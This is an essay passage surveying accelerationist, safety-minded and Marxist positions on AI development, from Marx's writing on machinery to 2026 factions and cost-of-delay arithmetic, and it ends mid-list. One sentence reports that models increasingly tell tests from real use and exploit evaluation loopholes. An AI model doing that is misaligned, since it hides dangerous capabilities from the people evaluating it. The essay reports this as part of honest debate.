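# Accelerationist, cautious and left-wing positions on AI development

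## What the camps disagree about

The camps disagree about how fast companies should build more capable AI systems, who should set the rules for those systems, and who should own and benefit from them. The dispute reached a wide public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By September 2026, several heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace, and President Donald Trump was refusing it.

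Accelerationists want technological and market change to go faster, which for AI means building the most capable systems quickly and with few restrictions. Cautious positions range from binding safety rules to slower development to a halt on the most advanced systems. Left-wing and Marxist critics ask first who owns the models and data centres, and what happens to people whose jobs the models can do. Accelerationism is older than today's AI products, and its adherents on both the left and the right often trace it to what Marx wrote about machines. It is different from the neo-Nazi doctrine of the same name, whose followers use terrorist violence to try to make society collapse.

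### Five terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Where the frontier begins matters because many proposed safety rules would apply only beyond it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no threshold for model size or computing power, because tools, permissions and operating conditions also move the boundary. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order instead set a numerical threshold: training that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations triggered regulatory duties. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), who compare manifestos from rival camps in *The Stories We Govern By*, object that this equates scale with danger. However, companies and officials can both work out in advance whether training will exceed the threshold.

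Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the common definition covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but in practice scientists work only on behaviour because they know so little about what coherent goals, if any, today's models have. Whether the intention is good is a separate question, since a perfectly aligned model would help a firm shrink its payroll if that was what the firm intended.

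Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, wants to ban it permanently. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the idea makes sense in its usual form, as they argue in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument that AI poses such a risk combines it with the two previous terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation that works on this risk, expects that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would disempower or kill people, either directly or as a side effect.

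Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good called its possible result an "intelligence explosion". *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the research organisation METR estimated in autumn 2026 that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had doubled within a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. An explosion would require each gain to bring the next one sooner. One doubling at one company is consistent with that, but also with a large one-time benefit from better tools.

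### Speed, rules and ownership

A person's view on how fast AI should develop doesn't settle who they think should govern or own it. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a September 2026 map of the main people in the dispute, sorts executives by pace and politicians by regulation. A single scale would not capture the position of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who wants rules fitted to particular uses of AI but no slowdown. Development could also slow without new laws if the few companies at the frontier agreed to it.

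People who share a worry about ownership can still disagree about pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks the real danger is AI in the hands of a few companies. Sanders has a similar view and calls AI a tool of "oligarchs". Zuckerberg concludes that access should be broad and that rules slowing American releases would give China the lead. Sanders wants a moratorium on new data centres and a one-time 50 percent tax on the leading AI firms, with the proceeds going into a public wealth fund. They differ partly because broad access doesn't change who owns the companies. Anyone may be able to use a model that Meta releases, but Meta still belongs to its shareholders.

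People who agree on the pace of AI development can still disagree about the rules. Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, appeared at the same conference in Washington in September 2026, and both wanted AI development to slow down. According to *The AI safety debate is confusing*, an NPR guide published by Texas Public Radio, Sanders called for a treaty with China to avoid an arms race, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology altogether.

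People who fear the same catastrophe disagree about how fast AI should develop. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describes a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities or to make sure that the most responsible developers stay in the lead. Under the second approach, someone who takes human extinction seriously may want a particular company to move faster. Left accelerationists favor speed for a different reason. They want to take over the technology that capitalism has produced and develop it further in order to end capitalism.

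These questions are logically separate, but a policy aimed at one can affect the others. A licence that a large company can easily afford may keep a small one out of the market, so a safety rule can end up determining who owns the industry. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, makes this complaint about safety regulation. A heavy tax on AI profits might likewise slow investment, whether or not its supporters care about the pace of development.

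### An invented case

Suppose a company has finished a model that can do most of the work of its clients' office staff, including invoices, claims, scheduling and routine letters. It can release the model now or after six more months of testing. The clients employ 20,000 of these staff at $50,000 a year each, so their wages for six months come to $500 million.

An accelerationist would ask what the delay costs. If the 20,000 move to other work of about the same value, then every six months without the model costs society roughly $500 million of output, before counting cheaper services for the clients' customers. She would also ask what the testers hope to learn that they would not learn sooner from ordinary use. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is the best-known text of this camp, calls markets a "discovery machine", and on that view release is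 the best test. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that the weak point is effective accelerationists' trust in markets to steer technology, more than their trust in technology. The objection has some force in the invented case, because the price clients pay for the model reflects its value to them and leaves out whatever the staff lose and any harm to outsiders.

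A safety advocate would ask what six months of testing can find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. More time helps only if the tests are good and the company would cancel the release after a bad result. The advocate would also ask whether the same model can break into other people's computers, help a novice make a weapon, or speed up the building of its successor. If it turned out to be good only at office work, many safety advocates would have little reason to hold it back on grounds of catastrophe, though Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that job loss has become a major concern in their movement too.

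Regulators have to settle who decides and on what evidence. The company proposes to test its own product and judge the result itself. An official who steps in early may write a useless test into law, and one who waits for proof may not act until after an accident. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". An EU regulator would also ask what the clients will use the model for, because the AI Act sets duties by category of risk. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise the Act for assuming that officials can identify risks beforehand and that those risks will not change. A firm might adopt a tool to sort invoices and, a year later, be using it to choose which customers to pursue for debt.

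A Marxist would ask who owns the model and who gets the $500 million. In Marxist terms the model is part of the means of production, the things people work with, and its owners can dismiss the people who used to do the work. The money that the accelerationist counts as lost output goes to the staff as wages during the six months of testing. If the staff find no comparable work after the release, total output hardly rises, and most of the money passes from them to the clients as profit and to the company as fees. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on a factual question, what the 20,000 do next. Andreessen argues that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed. A Marxist could accept this and still ask why automating clerical work should lead to dismissals when it could shorten the working week, and what wage the remaining staff can bargain for once their employer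 has a substitute for them.

The cautious and left-wing camps have different concerns, and meeting the demands of one would not meet those of the other. If a company delayed its model by six months, until it had passed every test and an independent authority had granted a licence, it would have done everything the cautious ask. The workers the model replaces would still lose their jobs, only six months later, and the savings would go to the same people. If a government instead bought the company, shared out the gains and released the model at once, a Marxist would have most of what she wanted, but nobody would know any better whether the model was safe.

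### The factions in 2026

NPR's guide groups effective accelerationists with the tech right as the camps most in favor of speed. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants to build AI as fast as possible. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who combine that goal with American nationalism. Its best-known figures include Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Justen thinks fewer people identify with e/acc now than in 2024 and that the tech right has absorbed its outlook. Trump's coalition also includes a populist right, which distrusts the large AI companies over jobs, child safety and religion. Its voices include Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson.

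Among those who fear catastrophe, NPR separates safety advocates, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In NPR's account, the altruists mainly supply money, while the safety advocates do the research and campaigning. This distinction is hard to maintain, because NPR places Eliezer Yudkowsky among the altruists although he co-founded MIRI and has called in print for a shutdown of AI development. Justen describes a single safety camp with two strands, one around Yudkowsky and one around the funder Coefficient Giving, and reports lingering bitterness between them. Some in the first strand regard Anthropic as a hypocrite for building what it warns about, while some in the second regard it as the cautious company that may prevent catastrophe. Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving also funds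 his employer.

Ethics critics like the computer scientist Timnit Gebru want attention to go to harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes them and the safety community as often opposed but sharing some concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet and expect its effects to take decades. Justen doesn't count this view as a tribe, arguing that nobody holds conferences or lobbies politicians on its behalf.

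NPR discusses Sanders as part of its account of the populist right, where he appears as Bannon's unlikely partner. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) treats the left-wing side of that partnership as a separate group, the AI Populists, who believe that the problem is who controls AI and not the technology. Gage's populists are technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Their position differs from that of Marxists, who would add that control follows from ownership.

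Many of the camps' names come from their opponents. Rival factions often use "doomer" as an insult for effective altruists, and Sacks has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Yet The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, a newspaper guide from the same month, uses the word as a plain heading for both Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In his manifesto, Andreessen dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". Flattering names cause problems too. Gage complains that a tracker of campaign money sorts political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", which groups her populists with a network that Anthropic helps to fund.

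Each side also attributes the other's position to self-interest. Accelerationists call the "doomers" a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. This would be regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they should restrain. Their critics point out that accelerationists profit from AI's success. Both charges can be true of particular people, but they are not evidence about whether six months of testing is worthwhile.

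Many people fit two camps or have moved between them. Elon Musk puts the chance of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent, but he also founded an AI company and spent heavily to elect Trump. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, had softened his position by mid-2025, and in September 2026 agreed that AI development should slow. His colleague Greg Brockman, who co-founded a political committee that campaigns against supporters of regulation, reportedly once organised a reading group for LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. In about 1998, Yudkowsky declared that the meaning of life, for the time being, was to reach the singularity (the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence) as fast as possible.

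## Marx on machines and the first accelerationists, 1857 to 2015

In a speech in Brussels in January 1848, Karl Marx supported free trade because of the damage it did. He argued that tariffs protected the existing order, while open markets broke up old nations and sharpened the conflict between workers and owners, so that free trade "hastens the social revolution". Nick Land, the English philosopher behind right-wing accelerationism, has cited the speech as an early statement of the accelerationist idea. *#Accelerate*, a 2014 anthology of the movement's texts, says Marx came closest to the idea in some pages on machines that he wrote in 1857–58.

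Left-wing critics of accelerationism also rely on Marx, mostly on *Capital*, whose first volume appeared in 1867. In it, Marx explains why competition forces firms to replace workers with machines, and he does not expect machines alone to free anyone.

### Why firms mechanise

Marx measures the value of a good by the labour time that society normally needs to make it. An employer buys a worker's ability to work for a day and pays her enough to live on. If she can produce the equivalent of her wage in part of the day, the employer keeps what she produces in the rest. Marx calls the hours that cover the wage necessary labour and the remaining hours surplus labour.

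Suppose that four hours of an eight-hour day cover the wage and the other four are surplus labour for the employer. The employer could get more surplus labour by making the day longer. Surplus labour also grows if farms and textile mills improve until food, clothing and the other things workers buy cost half as much. Two hours then cover a wage that buys the same goods, and surplus labour rises from four hours to six without a longer day. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, calls the extra gain relative surplus value. In his own example the day has 12 hours, and necessary labour, the part that covers the wage, falls from ten hours to six.

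This assumes that the worker keeps buying the same goods. If she wins a wage that buys 50% more, three hours cover it, surplus time is five hours, and both she and her employer gain. Real wages in industrial countries have risen several times over since Marx's day, so workers have taken a good part of the benefit. Marx's mechanism can still operate when real wages rise, because it concerns how the day divides between wage and profit and doesn't imply that machines make workers poorer.

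Marx argued that an individual firm, such as a shirt manufacturer, installs machines to earn a temporary extra profit, not to lower wages across the whole country. In his example, a worker makes 12 articles a day. Each sells for 12 pence, of which six replace materials and worn equipment. The wage is 60 pence a day, so the employer keeps 12 pence. One employer then doubles output to 24 articles and cuts the price to ten pence to sell them all. He takes in 240 pence, pays 144 for materials and equipment and 60 for the wage, and keeps 36, three times as much as before.

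His rivals' costs are still 11 pence an article, so at a price of ten pence they lose money on everything they sell. They have to adopt the new method or close. Once they have all adopted it, the price falls to nine pence and each employer's profit returns to 12 pence a day, unless the product is something that workers buy and its lower price reduces wages. Each firm therefore has good reason to mechanise before the others, although the advantage won't last. This argument doesn't require labour to be the source of all value, but it does require competition, because a firm with a patent or a well-kept secret can hold on to its extra profit for years.

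Firms do not buy every machine that would save labour, however. Marx imagines a machine that costs £3,000, as much as a year's wages for the 150 men it would replace. If the men spend half of each day covering their wages, they add £6,000 of value in that year, so the machine contains only half as much labour as it displaces. Using it would save society labour, but the employer, who pays £3,000 either way, would gain nothing. Marx reports that English employers ignored an American stone-breaking machine because they paid stone-breakers so little. In parts of the woollen industry, employers replaced children with machines only after the Factory Acts had limited children's hours and made them more expensive to employ. Low wages can therefore hold technology back, a point left accelerationists took up in the 2010s.

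Machines also don't shorten the working day of the people who remain. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half years does as much work as one that runs eight hours a day for 15, but its owner gets his money back in half the time and runs less risk that a better model will make it worthless first. In Britain it took legislation to reduce hours, most famously the Ten Hours Act of 1847, and Marx thought employers responded by speeding up the machines and getting more work out of each hour. In 1844 a manufacturer in Preston, Robert Gardner, cut the day in his two mills from 12 hours to 11. After about a year, output, costs and the workers' earnings were the same as before, which employers had insisted was impossible. The workers gained an hour of free time but worked harder in the other 11.

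### The falling rate of profit

In Marx's theory, a machine passes its own value on to the product as it wears out, and only living labour creates new value. Mechanisation therefore reduces the source of profit. Twenty-four workers who each do one hour of surplus labour a day provide 24 hours of it. If a machine lets two workers replace them, those two cannot provide 24 hours of surplus labour in a 12-hour day, because they work only 24 hours in total and part of that covers their wages.

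The rate of profit is s/(c+v), where c is spending on machines and materials, v is wages and s is surplus value. If c, v and s are all 50, the rate is 50/100, or 50 percent. If c rises to 150 and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 50/200, or 25 percent. *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels edited from Marx's manuscripts and published in 1894, has a table in which wages and surplus value stay at 100 each while c rises from 50 to 400, and the rate of profit drops from 66⅔ to 20 percent. Total profit can grow even as the rate falls. In another of Marx's examples, the workforce and surplus value both grow by half, yet the rate of profit halves because c almost quadruples.

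Marx knew that other things do change. Part III of *Capital Vol. III* lists the forces that slow the fall, including harder work, wages below their normal level, cheaper machines and materials, and foreign trade. He remarks that the real puzzle is why profits have not fallen faster. These forces can also reverse the fall. In the case where c has risen to 150, if mechanisation also halves the cost of wage goods, v drops to 25, s rises to 75, and the rate of profit is 75/175, about 43 percent. If it also halves the cost of machines and materials, c is 75 and the rate is 75 percent, higher than at the start. Marxists can reply that surplus value has a ceiling, since the workers in this example cannot produce more than 100 in total, whereas c has no such limit. But whether c keeps growing in value while machines and materials get cheaper is a question of fact. By calling his law a "tendency"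 that may take long periods to appear, Marx made it very hard to refute.

The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio raised a more basic objection in 1961: Marx had forgotten to ask why a firm would choose the new machines. *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit* (Nakatani and Hagiwara, 1997) sets out the theorem that Okishio proved. If real wages stay the same, a new method that lowers a firm's costs at current prices must raise the general rate of profit once prices have adjusted. This applies only to basic industries, roughly those that make the goods workers buy or the things needed to produce them.

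For example, an imaginary farm grows 100 sacks of grain a year, uses 40 as seed and pays 40 workers one sack each. That leaves a profit of 20 sacks on an outlay of 80, or 25 percent. A new method needs 60 sacks of seed but only ten workers for the same harvest. Seed used to cost the same as wages and now costs six times as much, the kind of change Marx expected to lower the rate of profit. But the outlay falls to 70 sacks, so the rate rises to 43 percent. A method that needed 75 sacks of seed and ten workers would lower the rate to 18 percent, so no farmer would choose it.

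Some critics thought the theorem trivial, since a method that cuts costs obviously raises profits. Nakatani and Hagiwara answer that the cut raises the innovator's profits at the old prices, but that its effect after every price has changed is not obvious. For example, a cheaper method in an industry that makes only luxuries leaves the general rate of profit unchanged.

Okishio and Marx keep different things constant. Okishio fixes the goods that a worker's wage buys. Marx's table fixes the ratio of surplus value to wages, which means that workers can buy more and more if productivity is rising. On the farm, workers at first received 40 of the 60 sacks left after seed, or two thirds. Suppose they bargain for and get two thirds again once the new method is in use. Ten workers now share about 27 of the remaining 40 sacks, the outlay is about 87 sacks, and the rate of profit is 15 percent, below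 the original 25. The farmer can't return to the old method, because at the new wage it would cost more grain than it yields. Basu and Orellana (2022), in *Marx after Okishio*, work out general conditions under which this happens, and they point out that Okishio himself came to regard a constant real wage as unrealistic.

This defends the falling rate of profit by making it depend on how well workers bargain, but Marx called it absurd to explain the fall by a rise in the rate of wages, except in unusual cases. Other defenders attack the theorem's assumptions about prices. *The Okishio Theorem*, a critic's "obituary" for it, lists eight premises, one of which is that inputs and outputs have the same price to begin with. If prices are always falling, a firm buys its machines at yesterday's prices and sells its output at today's lower ones. Replying to a similar argument, Nakatani and Hagiwara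 say it requires firms to misjudge the future indefinitely. *The Dynamics of the Profit Rate in an Extended Okishio Framework* (2025) drops the assumption of a fixed wage and models wages and the spread of new technology together. The difficulty for accelerationists is that faster mechanisation alone may make capitalism more profitable.

### The "Fragment on Machines"

Ten years before *Capital* appeared, Marx sketched a different ending in his notebooks of 1857–58, known as the *Grundrisse* ("outlines"). About twenty pages of them are now famous as *The Fragment on Machines*, though Marx did not give them that title. *General Intellect*, an essay on the concept of that name, dates the title to the early 1960s, when Italian Marxists were beginning to discuss the pages.

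In Marx's account, a craftsman uses a tool, but a worker in an automated factory steps to one side and watches over a process that largely runs itself. Output then depends less on hours worked than on the science built into the machinery. Marx writes that "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production" and calls this knowledge the "general intellect", using the English phrase in his German text. Pasquinelli's *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* connects the phrase with the British campaign for popular education in the 1820s, when *The London Magazine* wrote of "the general intellect of the country".

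Marx argues that capitalism contradicts itself because firms reduce labour time as far as they can, yet labour time is still the source of their profit and the measure of value. He concludes that an economy based on exchange value will break down once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth. Free time could then become the measure of a society's wealth.

This can be read as a forecast. Antonio Negri, Paolo Virno and other Italian theorists instead took it to describe the present, in which production depends on people's knowledge and cooperation, which firms find hard to measure or own. Accelerationists take it to suggest that automation pushed far enough will move society beyond capitalism.

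On the other reading, the pages are an early draft with a mistake in it. Heinrich, in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, calls them a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*, and Marques (2022), in *Intelecto geral*, takes a similar view. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, finds that they are mainly about machinery as fixed capital, with the general intellect a lesser theme, and that they treat labour and value too narrowly. *Capital* strongly supports this reading. In the chapter on relative surplus value, Marx asks why capitalists, who care only about exchange value, keep trying to lower the exchange value of their goods. He answers that cheaper goods raise the surplus. In the *Fragment* he had expected the same behaviour to bring the system down, but in *Capital* he presents it as the way the system makes money.

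In the chapter on machinery, Marx also replies to the idea that nobody can own knowledge. He observes that a law of electricity costs nothing to use once it has been discovered, but a telegraph needs expensive equipment. Whoever owns the equipment can charge for what the knowledge makes possible. Software is a good test of the *Fragment*, since another copy takes almost no labour. Copyright, subscriptions and control of the servers have let firms sell it at a large profit for decades, and exchange value has not collapsed as Marx predicted, though his description of the worker as someone who watches over machines has held up better.

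### Braverman on skill

Harry Braverman, an American who had worked as a coppersmith before going into publishing, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that modern management takes workers' knowledge away from them. His main example was Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed and redesigned factory tasks around 1900. Taylor wanted managers to collect what skilled workers knew, do all the planning themselves, and give each worker exact instructions. Braverman called the result the separation of conception from execution.

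Employers gain from dividing work by skill even if nobody works faster. Suppose a craftsman paid $40 an hour spends eight hours on a job, but only two of those hours need his skill. The job costs $320 in wages. If the employer gives the other six hours to someone paid $15 an hour, it costs $170. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, had made this point in 1832. Braverman thought machines took the division further. A machinist used to read a drawing and decide how to make each cut. With numerically controlled tools, a programmer in an office makes those decisions and the machinist watches a tape run. Marx had written that the worker in the machine factory becomes "a mere appendage". Braverman thought the same was now happening to clerks, and some Marxists have since extended the argument to AI.

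Braverman's critics had two main complaints. The first was that managers' plans always seem to succeed in his book, because he deliberately left out workers' attitudes and resistance. Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who took a job as a machine operator in a Chicago factory, described in 1979 how workers turned their production quotas into a game and cooperated far more than coercion could explain. The second was that employers may remove skill from one occupation while new skilled occupations grow elsewhere in the economy. Professional and technical jobs made up a rising share of employment throughout the twentieth century. Braverman's partial answer was that some of the apparent rise in skill came from the labels, since official statistics classed a machine operator with a few weeks' training as "semi-skilled" and a farmhand who could do dozens of jobs as unskilled. He was probably right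 about that, but it doesn't establish that average skill fell, and his examples are best taken as evidence about particular trades.

### "Accelerate the process"

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972, four years after the student revolt and general strike of May 1968. They describe societies as systems that attach desires and activities to fixed meanings. Food belongs to the family meal, for instance, and land to those whose ancestors farmed it. Capitalism loosens these ties by turning everything into something people can buy and sell. Deleuze and Guattari call this decoding, or deterritorialisation. They add that capitalism always replaces the old restraints with new ones, since it needs property, police and obedient families to function.

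In a much-quoted passage, Deleuze and Guattari ask what the revolutionary path would be. One answer, which they associate with the economist Samir Amin, is for poor countries to withdraw from the world market. They wonder whether it might be better to go further into "the movement of the market" and to "accelerate the process", a phrase they take from Nietzsche. This is close to Marx's view of free trade, but Marx expected open markets to produce a larger and angrier working class that would overthrow its employers. Deleuze and Guattari instead put their hope in desire, which they regard as a productive force that no social order can fully contain.

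It is unclear how literally they meant it. The passage consists mostly of questions, and the process they want to speed up is the loosening of fixed meanings, of which the market is only one cause. The book also describes capitalism as a system that runs on its own breakdowns, which is a reason to doubt that acceleration would bring it down. If capitalism replaces every restraint it removes, speeding it up may only make it remove and replace them faster. Jean-François Lyotard went further in *Libidinal Economy* (1974), where he claimed that English factory workers had enjoyed the destruction of their bodies and villages. He offered no testimony from the workers, whereas the factory inspectors and doctors whom Marx quotes describe child labour and infant deaths.

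### Land's inhuman capital

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and became the central figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students who mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels and jungle music. Land read the passage in *Anti-Oedipus* as an instruction and dropped its hope of human liberation. He treated capital as an alien intelligence that is assembling itself from human labour and technology and will eventually not need people.

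Land's reasoning draws on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which cancels changes. Capital uses positive feedback, because profits pay for better machines, which bring in more profits. Land sees governments, trade unions and moral rules as thermostats that humans have installed to slow this loop. Without them, he thinks, it would continue until a technological singularity in which machine intelligence replaces humanity, an outcome he thinks people should help bring about. He also sees no difference between intensifying capitalism and destroying it, because capitalism by nature constantly destroys its own earlier forms.

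Marx uses a similar image in his chapter on machinery, where he calls the automated factory a "mechanical monster" and writes that the automaton, as capital, has "intelligence and will" "in the person of the capitalist". Land leaves out that last phrase. In Marx's account the will belongs to the owners. Competition pushes them in one direction, but laws and strikes can push them in another. Marx's version fits more easily with the history of the factories, since Parliament shortened the working day and the mills continued to make money.

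The step from feedback to intelligence is also weak. A forest fire's own heat helps it spread, but the fire has no mind or plan. Unlike a fire, capital has prices and profits to direct it, but they direct investment towards whatever pays. As the stone-breakers show, that can mean leaving a machine unused. Even if Land is right that nobody controls the world economy as a whole, it doesn't follow that something inhuman does.

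If Land's prediction came true, people would lose everything they care about, and the only reason he gives them to help is a preference for intelligence over humanity. Someone who doesn't share that preference could accept all his facts and still conclude that the thermostats are worth defending.

Land left Warwick at the end of the 1990s, suffered a breakdown, and later moved to China. In the 2010s he joined the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement against equality and democracy, and argued for states run like companies by chief executives. These views fit badly with his earlier work, in which human decisions hardly mattered. Nonetheless, both his later work and his 1990s writings influenced effective accelerationism.

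### Noys and the name

The word "accelerationist" appears in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), but the British critic Benjamin Noys first used it to name a tendency. In *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) he applied it to Deleuze and Guattari, Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard as a criticism. He thought they were trying to go along with the forces of capitalist production and turn them against capitalism. Some of the people he was criticising, and many younger readers of Land, gladly adopted the label.

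Noys, who followed this up with *Malign Velocities* in 2014, thinks accelerationists wrongly favour the Marx of the *Communist Manifesto*, who marvels at what capitalism can build, over the Marx of *Capital*, who explains why it is so hard to escape. He also objects that they make exhausting work sound thrilling. Events after 1972 support his view, since markets spread over much of the world and old social ties loosened, yet capitalism came out stronger. An accelerationist can always reply that the process has not gone far enough yet, but would then need to explain how one could tell.

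These points count most against Land and Lyotard, and less against someone who agrees that acceleration alone will not end capitalism and wants to take over its technology by political means.

### The 2013 manifesto

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, then young academics in London, took that position in "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", which appeared online in May 2013. They wrote after the financial crisis, when governments across Europe were cutting spending. Much of the manifesto criticizes their own side, the left, for retreating into local projects, street protest and leaderless assemblies, none of which they thought could deal with global finance or climate change. They called this "folk politics".

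Williams and Srnicek accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they argue, but only within fixed limits, because every invention must make a profit for someone. It produces patent lawsuits and slightly better gadgets while people work as long as ever. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected a working week of about 15 hours within a century, but by 2013 working hours were still far longer. In their view, capitalism now holds technology back. Marx's £3,000 machine partly supports them, since an employer won't buy it when labour is cheap enough, even though it would save work. The general claim is harder to defend, because the same competition that makes firms cautious about such machines also forces them to copy any method that lowers costs.

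Williams and Srnicek want to keep the technology capitalism has built but use it for different ends. Logistics networks, economic models and large collections of data could help a society plan production and share out shorter working hours. They quote Lenin, who held that socialism was impossible without large-scale capitalist engineering. Their favourite precedent is Cybersyn, a telex network that Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile built to link state-run factories to a control centre. The government used it to keep supplies moving during a truck owners' strike in October 1972. A military coup ended the project less than a year later, before anyone could tell whether it could run an economy. Planning still faces Friedrich Hayek's objection that much of the knowledge planners need is scattered among people on the spot, and that market prices make use of it without anyone collecting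 it. Better computers help with the arithmetic, but they don't make people report truthfully what they need or can produce.

Braverman's book raises a more awkward objection, because it comes from the left. If managers design machines to take decisions away from workers, a workers' state that adopts the machines also adopts the hierarchy. Braverman's example was Lenin, who urged Soviet factories to study and adapt Taylor's methods. Soviet factories ended up dividing planners from manual workers much as Detroit's did. Williams and Srnicek accept that technology is not neutral and deny that it can save anyone without political struggle, but their manifesto offers no way to tell which systems people can repurpose and which they would have to rebuild. A railway could probably be repurposed. Software that sets the pace of work for warehouse staff would need different goals and different people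 to set them, and little of the original might remain after those changes.

Srnicek and Williams made the programme more concrete in *Inventing the Future* (2015), which largely avoids the word "accelerationism" because so many people were using it in incompatible ways. They make four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone, and a weaker attachment to the idea that people must earn their living. The demands support one another. Workers with a basic income can refuse bad jobs, so wages for those jobs rise and it becomes worthwhile to build machines to do them. Marx described the same mechanism in the woollen mills, where owners brought in machinery when child labour became more expensive.

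It also means that automation would come after the political victory, whereas in the *Fragment* it was supposed to bring that victory about. Somebody would first have to force higher wages and shorter hours on employers, and by 2015 union membership in most rich countries had been falling for decades. Marx thought working-class revolt had compelled Parliament to shorten the factory day. Williams and Srnicek hoped that a broad alliance, supported by think tanks and sympathetic media, could apply the same kind of pressure. Their model was the free-market intellectuals around Hayek, who had spent some thirty years preparing for power with funding from wealthy donors.

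## Calculating the cost of delay, 2003 to 2026

Land, Williams and Srnicek disagreed about where acceleration would lead, but none tried to work out how much would be lost by a year's delay. Some philosophers and economists did, treating slower development as a trade in which people wait longer for a technology's benefits in return for a lower chance of disaster. The answer depends mostly on whose lives count, how likely the disaster is, and how quickly the risk falls during the wait.

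### Ten million years for one percentage point

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, made the best-known early calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which opens with an apparent argument for haste. He supposes that ten billion people could live around an average star and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. On those figures, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

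Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because delay would lose only the lives at the start of this future, while extinction would lose all of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million, so he estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Since no realistic policy could delay technology by more than a few decades, the loss from delay hardly matters by this estimate. Bostrom coined his title phrase, "astronomical waste," for the loss from delay, but later writers mostly use it for the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry of that name points out.

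The calculation counts a person who might exist in a million years as equal to someone alive today, which many people reject. It also assumes the future will be safe once humanity gets through the present danger. If every century instead carried a 10 percent chance of extinction, humanity could expect only about ten more centuries, and reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would add about ten years to that expectation.

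### Which technology comes first

Bostrom had proposed a more practical rule, differential technological development, in his 2002 paper "Existential Risks". Under this rule, people should slow the technologies that raise the risk of extinction and speed up the ones that protect against it. He thought the order in which technologies arrive was easier to change than whether they arrive at all. A way of making vaccines quickly, for example, is much more useful if it exists before amateurs can design a virus.

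For AI, the principle favours work on alignment and on defences against hacking over work that makes models more capable. But the same research often does both. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes it as a key technique behind ChatGPT, the product that set off the present race.

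In 2004 the philosopher Max More published the "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. More led the Extropians, a movement that hoped technology would overcome ageing and other human limits. He put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, and he wanted regulators to count the losses it causes, including the cures that nobody develops because of it. He accepted restrictions where serious harm was reasonably likely.

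More's rule suits technologies whose mistakes people can survive and correct, as they have with cars and most drugs. If a mistake could kill everyone, proof might come too late. But he was right that caution also harms people, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can name them.

### The break-even sum

Most people care more about those now alive than about future settlers in other galaxies. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would end those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people. A year's delay would therefore save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion).

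Each assumption can be changed:

- If AI prevented only a third of deaths, the break-even cut would fall to about 0.24 points. An even chance that it works at all would halve the figure again.
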